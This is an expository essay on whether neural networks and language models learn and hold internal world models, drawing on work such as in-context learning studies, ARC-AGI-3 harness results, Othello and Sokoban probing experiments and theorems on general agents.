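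In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued for comparing a network's training to evolution rather than to learning within an animal's lifetime. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch and a foal can walk within hours, so much of what animals do owes little to their own experience. Their genes build a brain that already has a useful structure, which also helps them learn the rest quickly. If he is right, the abilities of a newly released language model are more like a newborn animal's instincts, though very elaborate ones, than like things an animal has learned.

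Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution is a kind of learning. Suppose half of a population is of type A, and A leaves twice as many offspring as the rest. In the next generation, A makes up (0.5 × 2)/1.5, or two thirds. The same calculation applies to someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of one half and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. They should raise the probability to two thirds. Watson and Szathmáry also think evolution can generalise. Selection can strengthen the links between genes that are useful together, much as training strengthens useful connections in a network, and descendants may then produce good combinations that selection never tested.

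We can't use this parallel to decide which comparison is right. If evolution learns, then resembling evolution is no reason to deny that training is learning. Biologists distinguish learning from evolution by whether an individual changes. Ordinary training has no population or offspring. The same network persists throughout and ends with different weights, so by the biologists' test it has learned.

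Zador's argument gives another reason not to compare training with evolution. He estimated that a full list of the connections in a human brain would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome holds roughly 6 × 10⁹ bits, some 600,000 times fewer, so genes can pass on only compact rules for growing a brain. Training doesn't have this bottleneck and sets every weight directly, the way experience adjusts the connections between neurons.

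Two facts still support comparing training to evolution. First, Davies requires a learner to make the change itself, but a separate program computes a network's errors and adjusts its weights. The learner in training is arguably the network together with that program, and the developers release only the network. Second, people use copies of the network, and a copy was not itself trained. It resembles the slime mould that acquired a tolerance of the repellent by fusing with a trained one. Gómez-Sena's *What Predictive Brains Inherit* describes an animal's starting assumptions as competence inherited from a slower process of testing. This description also fits a copy's weights, whatever one calls the process that produced them.

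If nothing that happens in use counts as learning, the choice has these consequences.

| Training is | The network in use resembles | "Can learn" | "Has learned or can learn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own learning | A thinker who can form no new memories | Not met | Met |
| Its evolution | An animal with only innate skills | Not met | Not met |

Ginsburg and Jablonka's criterion is whether a system can learn. A network with frozen weights fails it on either comparison, unless the network can still learn while people are using it.

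### Learning from the text of one session

Suppose we give a language model the made-up sequence "blick red dax blue blick". The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer computes three more lists for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To process the latest token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens by multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the results. It then averages the tokens' values, giving the most weight to the best matches. This process is called attention. After many layers, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

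In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a common way in which two such layers work together. The earlier layer marks each token with the token that came before it, so "red" is marked with "blick". When "blick" comes up again, the later layer finds the token with that mark, "red", and makes it more probable. The weights don't change, and nothing in training could have paired "blick" with "red". Yet the model has encoded the pairing, stored it in its keys and values, and recalled it when "blick" returned, as Birch and colleagues require.

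Researchers have also asked whether a session's text can act like training. Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google gave a general argument in 2025. Let a be the signal that reaches a layer with weights W, and let the earlier text add Δ to it. The layer then computes W(a + Δ). But it would compute the same thing without the earlier text if its weights were W + ΔW, where

ΔW = (WΔ)aᵀ / (aᵀa).

If W, a and Δ are the single numbers 3, 2 and 1, the layer gives 3 × (2 + 1) = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 1.5, and (3 + 1.5) × 2 is also 9. The text therefore has the effect of a temporary change in the weights.

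This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that fixed weights rule out learning by definition. It is poor evidence that a model learns, because the algebra holds for any text that alters the signal, including text that teaches nothing. An earlier result is more specific. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention in a simplified form can carry out a step of the standard training method. Suppose the text gives pairs of inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, and the task is to predict y for a new x with a weighted sum w·x. If w starts at zero, one training step with a learning rate of 1 sets w to Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction is

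w·x = Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

Attention also computes the right-hand side when the keys are the old inputs, the query is the new input and the values are the answers. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the answers 2 and −1. For a new input (1, 1), both calculations give 2 − 1 = 1. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training small networks on such problems produced much the same solution without its being built in. Large language models use a more complicated form of attention on much messier data, so the result shows only that they could work this way.

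Some newer designs have an error-correcting rule built in. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, has layers that keep a table S and revise it as they read:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

k stands for the cue, v for what goes with it and β for the size of the correction. Qwen3-Next also lets old entries fade. If k is a list with a 1 for each cue present and a 0 for the others, the correction follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule again, but while the model is in use. Such a layer would show blocking, since adding a new cue leaves no error to correct when the earlier cues already predict the outcome.

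Improvement within a session may still come from recognising a task rather than learning one. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models sets of worked examples and replaced the correct answers with random ones. The models did nearly as well as they had with correct answers, so they had mostly used the examples to identify the kind of question. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the answers, for instance by labelling favourable reviews as negative. Small models kept to what they had acquired in training, but the largest followed the reversed labels. Reversing the labels helps to show whether a model's answers depend on how the examples and labels are paired, much as presenting signals and food unpaired does in a conditioning experiment.

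### Whether a session is long enough

Birch and colleagues set no minimum time for storage. One possible rule, based on the flytrap example, is that a learned change should outlast the task in which it arose. This doesn't exclude language models, because a session can contain many tasks, and a model can use what it found out on the first level of a game when it reaches the sixth.

Corcoran and colleagues' distinction between states and parameters is harder to apply. The stored keys and values are states in that they arise from the incoming text and disappear with it. But in the usual design, a word's entries stay the same for the rest of the session, while the activity they influence changes with every new word. During that time they behave like parameters, more clearly than the slowly settling pressures in the simulated slime mould do.

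A language model can meet the learning criterion whether each session or the whole network counts as the individual, because the criterion requires an ability to learn but sets no minimum for retention. If each session is a separate individual, it starts with trained weights, learns for an hour and then ceases to exist. A mayfly that learned something on its only day as an adult would still have learned it. If the network is a single individual, it forgets everything after every conversation. That would make it a very poor learner, but an animal that forgot every night what it had learned that day could still learn.

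### Earlier machines with fixed weights

Learning with fixed weights is older than language models. In 1994, Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer used artificial evolution to produce small networks whose weights never changed during a trial. In one task, a simulated agent had to find out whether a landmark was on the same side as its goal or the opposite side, and then use that information. The networks were recurrent, so they could keep a trace of earlier events.

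Eduardo Izquierdo, Inman Harvey and Beer extended this in 2008 to networks that had to associate a temperature with food. When only a few temperatures were possible, the best networks behaved much like a machine with a few separate internal states, as the switch in the simulated gene network does. When the temperature could take any value in a range, the networks' memory varied continuously and could no longer be described as a set of separate states.

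Nobody disputes what evolved and what was learned in these experiments, because both processes can be observed directly. The same is true of the digital organisms in Michigan State University's *Evolution of Learning Is Key to Better Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an account of work by Anselmo Pontes and colleagues. These organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves with mutations. They had to follow a trail, and signals beside it indicated the direction to any program that could interpret them.

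The first programs could neither sense nor move. Over many generations, their descendants began to move, then to tell signals apart, then to back up after a wrong turn. After one mistake, a few could also connect the signal with the turn they should have taken and follow the rest of the trail without error. Some could relearn when the experimenters switched the signals halfway. These programs evolved the ability to learn through mutation and selection, but each learned from its own wrong turn which way to go at a signal.

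Someone who likens training to evolution can describe language models in the same way. On this view, training explains why a model can learn from a session, and the session explains what it learns.

### Notes that last and weights that change

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where a system built around a large language model can keep information, namely the model's weights, the text of the current session, and external files, user profiles or databases. Other software searches these external stores and puts relevant parts back into the text. An agent (a system that uses a language model to choose actions) can therefore write a note about a mistake on Monday and avoid the mistake on Friday without any change to its weights.

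Changing the weights themselves is difficult, because learning something new damages what was learned before. For example, suppose a learner follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule with αβ = 0.5. After one trial in which two cues together predict an outcome of 1, it gives each cue a strength of 0.5. It then sees the first cue alone, always without the outcome, until that cue's strength is close to zero. Its prediction for the pair has now dropped from 1 to about 0.5, although it has not seen the pair again. Strengths of 0 and 1 would have fit both kinds of trial, and the learner would have found them if the trials had been mixed. In large networks, which share weights among far more tasks, researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

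Continual learning is the attempt to let a network keep learning without losing what it learned earlier. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a language model write its own study material about a passage and then train on it. The model's accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without seeing it, rose from about 33 to 47 per cent. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google have designed a memory module whose weights keep changing during use, and change most after surprising input.

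These methods are not yet the normal way to run a language model. Lin (2026) lists persistent online learning among the things that current models lack. Companies sometimes use records of conversations to train later versions, but then the learning occurs in a successor model. Simpler programs have long learned persistently during use. Many spam filters, for example, revise the weight they give to a word whenever the user marks a message as junk, and they keep the revision. Such a filter therefore meets the learning criterion more clearly than the most capable language models do, and few people would want a criterion of cognition to imply that.

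### Games without instructions

Testing how well a machine learns in use requires a task whose rules it has to discover. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions. Nobody tells the player what the cells represent, what the actions do or what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100 per cent means doing at least as well as those people on every level.

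At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent on the games that ARC Prize keeps from the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent by July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The September results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* were much higher, but they depended on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models in general, which preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

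| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two scores usually quoted, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different reasoning settings. At the high setting, changing the harness raised the same network's score from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent. More reasoning helped mainly when Astra had only its notes, and made almost no difference when it could keep its earlier work. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, judges intelligent but less useful in many ways.

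OpenAI had found a similar effect with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from the 13.3 per cent that Zeng and colleagues report to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game no leading model on the official leaderboard got beyond the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both changes.

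### Where the learner ends

The network's weights were the same in both columns of the table, so the difference lies in what the whole system could remember. If the question is whether Astra as people use it can learn, the harness with more memory is the fairer test, just as a fair test of a rat's learning wouldn't wipe most of its memory after each lever press. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rivals can't use the software behind Astra's top score. That is a reason to be careful with rankings, but it doesn't affect whether what Astra worked out about a game counts as learning.

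Lin recommends evaluating the system as people run it, including its tools and memory, rather than the network alone. This is the right unit for assessing learning. An agent that keeps notes behaves differently on Friday because of what happened on Monday, although its network has not changed and the notes do nothing without the network. If someone gives the notes to another copy of the network, that copy gains the lesson without the experience, as the untrained slime mould did, so only the system that wrote the notes has learned the lesson from its own past.

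So we need to know what the designers put into the rest of the system. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a hand-made harness that scored 97.1 per cent on a game its makers knew and 0 on an unfamiliar one. Most of the relevant knowledge had evidently come from the makers. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but The Decoder reports that he accepts general settings that any customer can use.

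Zeng and colleagues' harness falls between these. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan with it. They report a score of about 99 per cent on the public games, which ARC Prize has not verified. They reran the low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a comparable system, Tycho, with a self-reported 100 per cent. In both cases people supplied the method of investigation, much as evolution supplied bees with a readiness to learn about flowers. But the systems still had to work out each game's rules by playing it, which is enough to meet the learning criterion.

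### The tests for unlimited learning

Birch and colleagues' five features ask for much more than the criterion does, and they suit the session better than training.

**Compound cues.** In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained small networks on examples from randomly generated functions, then showed them examples from new functions. The networks could learn several kinds of function from these examples, including decision trees, which can express a rule such as "A or B but not both". The simplified attention that imitates a single training step can't learn that rule from the two cues alone, for the same reason the Rescorla-Wagner rule can't. Deeper networks can, because attention combines features of different tokens as they appear, without needing a ready-made unit for every pair. The new functions came from the same families as those in training, so the result doesn't show that a network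 can learn every possible combination.

**Novel cues.** Language models can handle cues that have no history of reward, such as a made-up word like "blick" or a coloured shape in a hidden game. They register every cue using tokens already in their vocabulary, but an animal also has to be able to see a light before it can learn what the light means.

**Second-order conditioning.** ARC-AGI-3 gives no reward for useful intermediate steps, so a player has to value some situations only because they lead to others. ARC Prize quotes a plan from Astra's notes that extends one mechanism, retracts another and then shortens the first. This serves the same function as second-order conditioning, but Astra may value the steps because of planning rather than past pairings. A direct test would pair a new cue with success and later pair a second cue with the first.

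**Trace conditioning** tests whether a system can link a cue to an outcome that comes after a gap. The gap is no obstacle while the cue is still in the stored text, but it becomes one when the harness discards what the model had worked out. The same network can therefore pass or fail, depending on how the harness is set.

The largest models can follow reversed labels, which suggests that they can revise what they take a cue to predict. The test Birch and colleagues have in mind goes further, because the outcome itself becomes good or bad for the animal. A model may choose differently as soon as a user tells it that the goal has changed, but the new goal comes from the user.

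On this evidence, a language model with enough memory has at least four of the five abilities in some form during a session, and part of the fifth. Birch and colleagues expected the abilities to be present or absent together in animals under natural conditions. In Astra's case, an engineer can weaken the memory across delays without affecting the ability to tell combinations apart in the text at hand. So even if the five form a natural group in animals, finding some of them in a machine doesn't show that it has the others.

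This kind of learning also does not accumulate by itself. Unlike an octopus, which can build on what it discovered last week, a model without lasting notes starts each session from the same point.

### Values, soft bodies and growing up

Before any of these results, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) held in *When Will Robots Be Sentient?* that nobody had built an artificial agent capable of domain-general learning. They argued that such an agent would need the architecture of unlimited associative learning. That architecture would in turn need great sensitivity to the environment and an ultimate value, such as the system's own persistence, that gives all its behaviour and learning a shared context. They added that the machine might have to be made of soft materials and that its body and behaviour might have to develop together in stages.

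Astra has nothing like a soft body or a childhood, and no clear candidate for an ultimate value. Training rewarded some outputs over others, but it ended before release, and when Astra is in use, its goal comes mostly from the user or the task. Gómez-Sena predicts that artificial systems with values supplied from outside will fail in characteristic ways, because their values, unlike an organism's, don't come from the need to maintain themselves.

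If Astra nonetheless learns in a domain-general way, at least one of Bronfman and colleagues' requirements is not necessary for such learning. They could reply that a set of puzzle games is not a general domain. ARC Prize partly supports this reply. It says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The reply is fair, but it is narrower than it would have been in 2021, when they could point to a general failure of machines to learn unfamiliar tasks. They now have to say which tasks a system without an ultimate value can't learn, and why lacking that value prevents it from learning them.

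Their demands may be more plausible as conditions for sentience, the paper's subject. The learning criterion for cognition includes none of them, so a hard machine whose goals come from others qualifies if it can learn at all.

### Practice on the test

Language models are trained on many descriptions of learning experiments. A researcher might describe a blocking experiment to a model in words, with a tone, a light and food, and ask how strongly it expects food after the light. The model may answer as a well-trained rat would respond because its training text describes how rats respond. Jonathan Birch calls the corresponding difficulty in the study of sentience the gaming problem, since a system trained on human writing can produce the signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything.

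ARC-AGI-3 reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it. ARC Prize (2026) says that players can't memorise the games, because it keeps a set of them hidden. But developers can train a model on games of the same type. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public, though nobody has shown that the model was trained on the actual tasks. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

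A player who knows the rules before the first move has not learned them from the game. The possibility of prior knowledge also makes Astra's efficiency harder to interpret. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It could learn faster from experience, or it could have had less to learn because of its training. The human players were not beginners either, since they had their own experience of games.

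Someone who has played many card games picks up a new one quickly but still has to learn it, and the same can be true of a trained system. To test this, an experimenter needs a fact that the system could not have learned from earlier reading. For example, a computer could choose at random whether each of ten new symbols opens the left or the right door. A player who has only read about such games would guess all ten correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. If a system gets them right after seeing each symbol's door once, and adjusts when the computer chooses again, it has learned those pairings during the game, though its training may explain why one example of each was enough.

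## Whether trained machines have internal models

A system that gets all ten symbols right has learned which door each one opens, but it could have only a list of pairings or a working model of the game, since both would lead to the same choices. With an artificial network, researchers can also look beyond the choices, because they can read and change every number inside it.

Suppose a network receives the moves of a board game one at a time. Researchers can record its activity at many points in many games and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict from that activity what is on each square. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activity carries information about the board. This isn't enough to show an internal model, because the network might never use that information. The probe may also be working out the position itself, since a powerful enough program could reconstruct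 the board from a list of moves. Researchers therefore compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the raw input or on an untrained network's activity.

Researchers can also alter a network's internal activity so that it corresponds to a different board position. If the network then acts as if the board had changed, it uses that information. They can also change the conditions, for instance by closing a road on a network's usual route, and check whether its behaviour still makes sense as a whole. This tests how much of the world's structure the network has captured. A failure is harder to interpret, because a network could have a good model and use it badly.

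### A board that nobody showed the network

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) combined decoding with alteration to study a network trained on the board game Othello. In the game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and a player who encloses a row of the opponent's discs flips them. The network was a variant of GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. It received only transcripts of games, without being told the rules or that there was a board, and had to predict a legal next move. There are far too many possible games for it to memorise.

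A probe could nevertheless read the position from the trained network's activity. In the best layer it got about 2 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when the network had random weights. The experimenters then altered the activity to represent a board with one disc changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on that board. The predictions contained about 2.7 errors per position without the alteration and about 0.1 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't simply have been recalling games from its training.

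These results needed a fairly complicated probe. A simple probe, which only adds up weighted activity, misread about one square in five when it had to tell black from white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the network and found that it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc changes category every turn. A simple probe was enough once it was used to look for ownership instead of colour. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

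*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99 per cent accuracy in relating the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and similar features across the models. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites an analysis that found the original network's model of the board was fragmented, and warns that a probe can make a faulty model look sound.

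Even a fragmented board can meet the weak version of the model criterion, because its states correspond to discs and the network uses them to predict legal moves. If the network takes its own predictions as input, it can continue a game without players or an external board, which is a form of detached running. But it doesn't choose moves for their results, because the training games consisted of random legal moves and nothing in training rewarded good play.

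### Good directions from an impossible map

A program can predict legal moves without any information about the position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game like Connect Four with seven columns, each with room for a thousand discs. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

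They propose two tests of coherence instead. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should allow at least one continuation after one sequence but not after the other. On a grid of streets, for example, "north, then east" and "east, then north" can lead to the same corner. A traveller who thinks the next street is open after one route and closed after the other doesn't have a coherent map.

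Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns the networks predicted were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and their activity appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that the directions implied, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. They report that closing 1 per cent of the streets to force detours cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

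Probes could decode the taxi's location from the network's inner state, so that state varies with where the taxi is. To mirror the city, it would also have to change correctly with every turn, and the coherence tests show that it often doesn't. Decoding the location on ordinary journeys could easily miss these errors.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later study by Vafa and others, tests how a trained network handles a new problem in a domain it was trained on. The experimenters repeatedly adapt the network to a small artificial data set and examine how it predicts the cases it hasn't seen. Someone who understood Newton's mechanics would make predictions consistent with it. One network had trained on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems and predicted their positions very accurately. But when the experimenters adapted it to predict the force on a planet, the formula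 that best described its answers looked nothing like Newton's law, and a different sample of solar systems gave a different formula.

The network may still have an internal model. Kelvin's tide predictor, Craik's example of a model, contains no law of gravity either, and astronomers predicted the planets' positions quite well before Newton. The orbit network may mirror the planets in a similar way, but it seems to lack what it needs to work out how they would move if their star were twice as heavy. The result therefore counts against the strong kind of model much more than the weak kind.

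### A plan inside a model-free agent

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks predict sequences, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that acts to reach a goal. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by a model-free method over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no model of what a push does, but they did give it a memory laid out like the grid and three rounds of computation before each move.

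Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if it ever did either. Together, these predictions give a path for the agent and a route for each box. Probes given the agent's internal activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent had worked out much of its route in advance.

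The decoded routes grew from one round of computation to the next, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one puzzle, the agent first planned an obvious route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, its plans improved although nothing on the board had changed.

They then tried to change the agent's plans. They made 200 puzzles in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference, it chose the short way. They added the pattern for "never" to the part of its memory corresponding to the short way, and the pattern for the correct direction to the part corresponding to the start of the long way. The table gives the percentage of puzzles the agent then solved the long way, and the percentage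 when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

| Layer altered | Agent's path: decoded pattern | Agent's path: random pattern | Box's route: decoded pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns are an important control because almost any disturbance might push the agent off the short path. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the alteration changed the rest of the decoded plan, in response to the objection that the decoded pattern only makes the agent avoid certain squares and involves no plan.

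The experiment is good evidence that the plan guides the agent's actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it consists largely of individual puzzles in which the agent replaced a bad route with a better one. If those examples are typical, the agent meets the strong version of the model criterion, even though its designers gave it neither a model nor a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether such agents can learn to plan in general.

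### Agents with a built-in world model

Other agents have a model by design. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" still surprisingly ambiguous. Researchers use the term for programs that predict how a situation will change, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. A video generator can therefore be called a world model even if no agent uses it to choose anything.

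MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, uses its model before every move. Given an inner state and a possible move, the model predicts the next inner state and any reward. MuZero simulates many sequences of moves and favours first moves that lead to the best predicted results. It therefore compares actions it has not taken and chooses by their predicted outcomes, as the strong criterion requires. The model is trained only to predict rewards, good moves and the likely result, so it need not represent every detail of the board.

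Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents use their model differently, by practising inside it. Dreamer learns to predict how a compressed description of its surroundings would change after each action. It then practises on short imagined sequences and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that turn out well. It learned this way to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task with many steps, without copying human players. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned the task from recordings of other players, without practising in the game.

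When Dreamer acts in the game, a separate part of the network picks an action directly from the model's description of the present situation, normally without simulating anything. Like Dyna, a much less powerful relative, Dreamer trains habits on simulated experience. During training, it evaluates actions it has not taken, but in use it acts on the resulting habits. A copy that no longer trains still uses an internal model to keep track of its situation, so it meets the weak criterion, but it meets the strong one only if comparisons made during training count.

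Recent work increasingly judges world models by what an agent can do with them. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) recommends training an agent inside the model and then testing it in the real world without further training. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) cites a benchmark where pixel accuracy predicted success far less well than how faithfully the model responded to actions. A video model that shows a cup filling with realistic water whether or not anyone turns on the tap can't help a robot decide what to do.

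### What success at many goals implies

MuZero and Dreamer have models because their designers wanted them to. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a sufficiently capable agent could do without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain assumptions it could not. The world in their theorem has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent can take one of at least two actions. They assume that:

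- the agent sees the whole state of the world;
- it can get from any state to any other;
- the probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes;
- the agent doesn't choose at random;
- for any goal with up to n successive steps, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

An observer can then estimate each of the probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. If P̂ is the estimate, the error is at most

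|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door, and each push has a 0.7 probability of opening it. The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a left button and then have the door open on at most k of ten pushes, or press a right button and then have it open on more than k. The door opens more than six times in ten with a probability of 0.65, and more than seven times with a probability of 0.38. A perfect robot therefore presses right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. The observer can infer from this switch that each push has about a 0.7 probability of opening the door, without asking the robot for an estimate.

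The bound tightens as the agent handles longer goals. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.22 for goals of up to 11 steps, but no larger than 0.07 for goals of up to 101. For a rare event with a P of 0.01, the bound for 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so even this agent may treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which broke the last assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

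The theorem doesn't apply to agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities. The room controller that satisfied the good regulator theorem with three fixed instructions had only immediate goals. Researchers can use the new theorem to recover what follows from each action, whereas the Othello probes recovered only the present state.

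### Hidden states and random choices

Few real agents see everything or act without any randomness. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the assumptions that they do, and requires only that the agent do well on average. Each goal is a bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has a probability of 0.8, betting on it wins 80 per cent of the time and betting against it wins 20 per cent. An agent that bets the wrong way once in 25 times wins 77.6 per cent of the time, which is 97 per cent of the best possible result. An agent that does this well on such bets can't bet the wrong way more often, so something inside it must distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

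The agent must also have a memory. A guard who sees a closed door needs to know whether anyone went in earlier, but the door looks the same either way. Nayebi proves that an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish such histories will lose some of its bets. But simple bets show only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than not. An observer who wants to recover the probability itself has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds.

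*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an observer can recover the probabilities from a good enough agent even if every state of the world looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals concern the real states, whether or not the agent can see them. In the proof, the best the agent can do is pick the likelier of two goals with its first action and then move mostly at random. It may reach a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that a perfect agent might not need to know the hidden world at all if the goals concerned only what it can observe, and that the result might fail if speed mattered.

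### Whether the agent uses what an observer recovers

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A robot that only looks up stored answers illustrates the difference. The proof needs only certain goals, and Nayebi reports that their number grows in proportion to the goals' depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. In a world with 20 states and five actions, there would be on the order of 100,000 such goals at depth 50. A designer could calculate the best choice for each one in advance and store the list in the robot, together with directions for getting from any state to any other. An observer could still recover the world's probabilities from the robot's choices.

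The list might still be a model in the weak sense, because it corresponds to which events follow from which and, as Thobani requires, this correspondence explains the robot's success. But the robot doesn't compare outcomes when it chooses, and neither did the cleverest imitator in the two-step task. So the theorem supports the claim that capable agents meet the weak criterion, but leaves open whether they meet the strong one.

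A list becomes much less plausible if the agent can handle every goal up to a given depth. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows as a double exponential, so even a small world soon has more of them than any machine could store. An agent that handles goals it has not encountered before must compute its answers somehow. An obvious way is to predict results with a model, but researchers would have to look inside the agent, as Bush and colleagues did, to find out whether it does this.

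Nayebi also shows that an observer can in general recover predictions about the results of possible future actions, but not what would have happened if a past action had been different. Suppose two levers each produce food half the time, and an animal pulls the left one and gets nothing. From the probabilities, it can predict how likely either lever is to produce food next time. It can't work out whether the right lever would have produced food this time, because the levers might always succeed together, or one might succeed exactly when the other fails. Comparing future actions, which is the core of the strong criterion, requires only the predictions. Corcoran and colleagues' third creature would need the missing information to judge how a past decision would have turned out if it had chosen differently.

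### Representation in language models

The theorem applies to language models only if they reliably reach many long goals in a world of the right kind, which nobody has shown for the open-ended world in which people use them. The debate about language models therefore depends more on what researchers find inside them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations partly drive what these models do, and opposes the view that they only memorise text and look up likely continuations. On his account, an inner state represents something if:

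- it carries information about that thing;
- the system can use the information;
- using it enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change slightly;
- the state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

Yetman holds that these conditions are sufficient together but doesn't claim that each is necessary. A map of Toronto meets them when someone navigates by it, but not when they use it to mop up milk. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed, so the map still meets them if someone consistently holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost.

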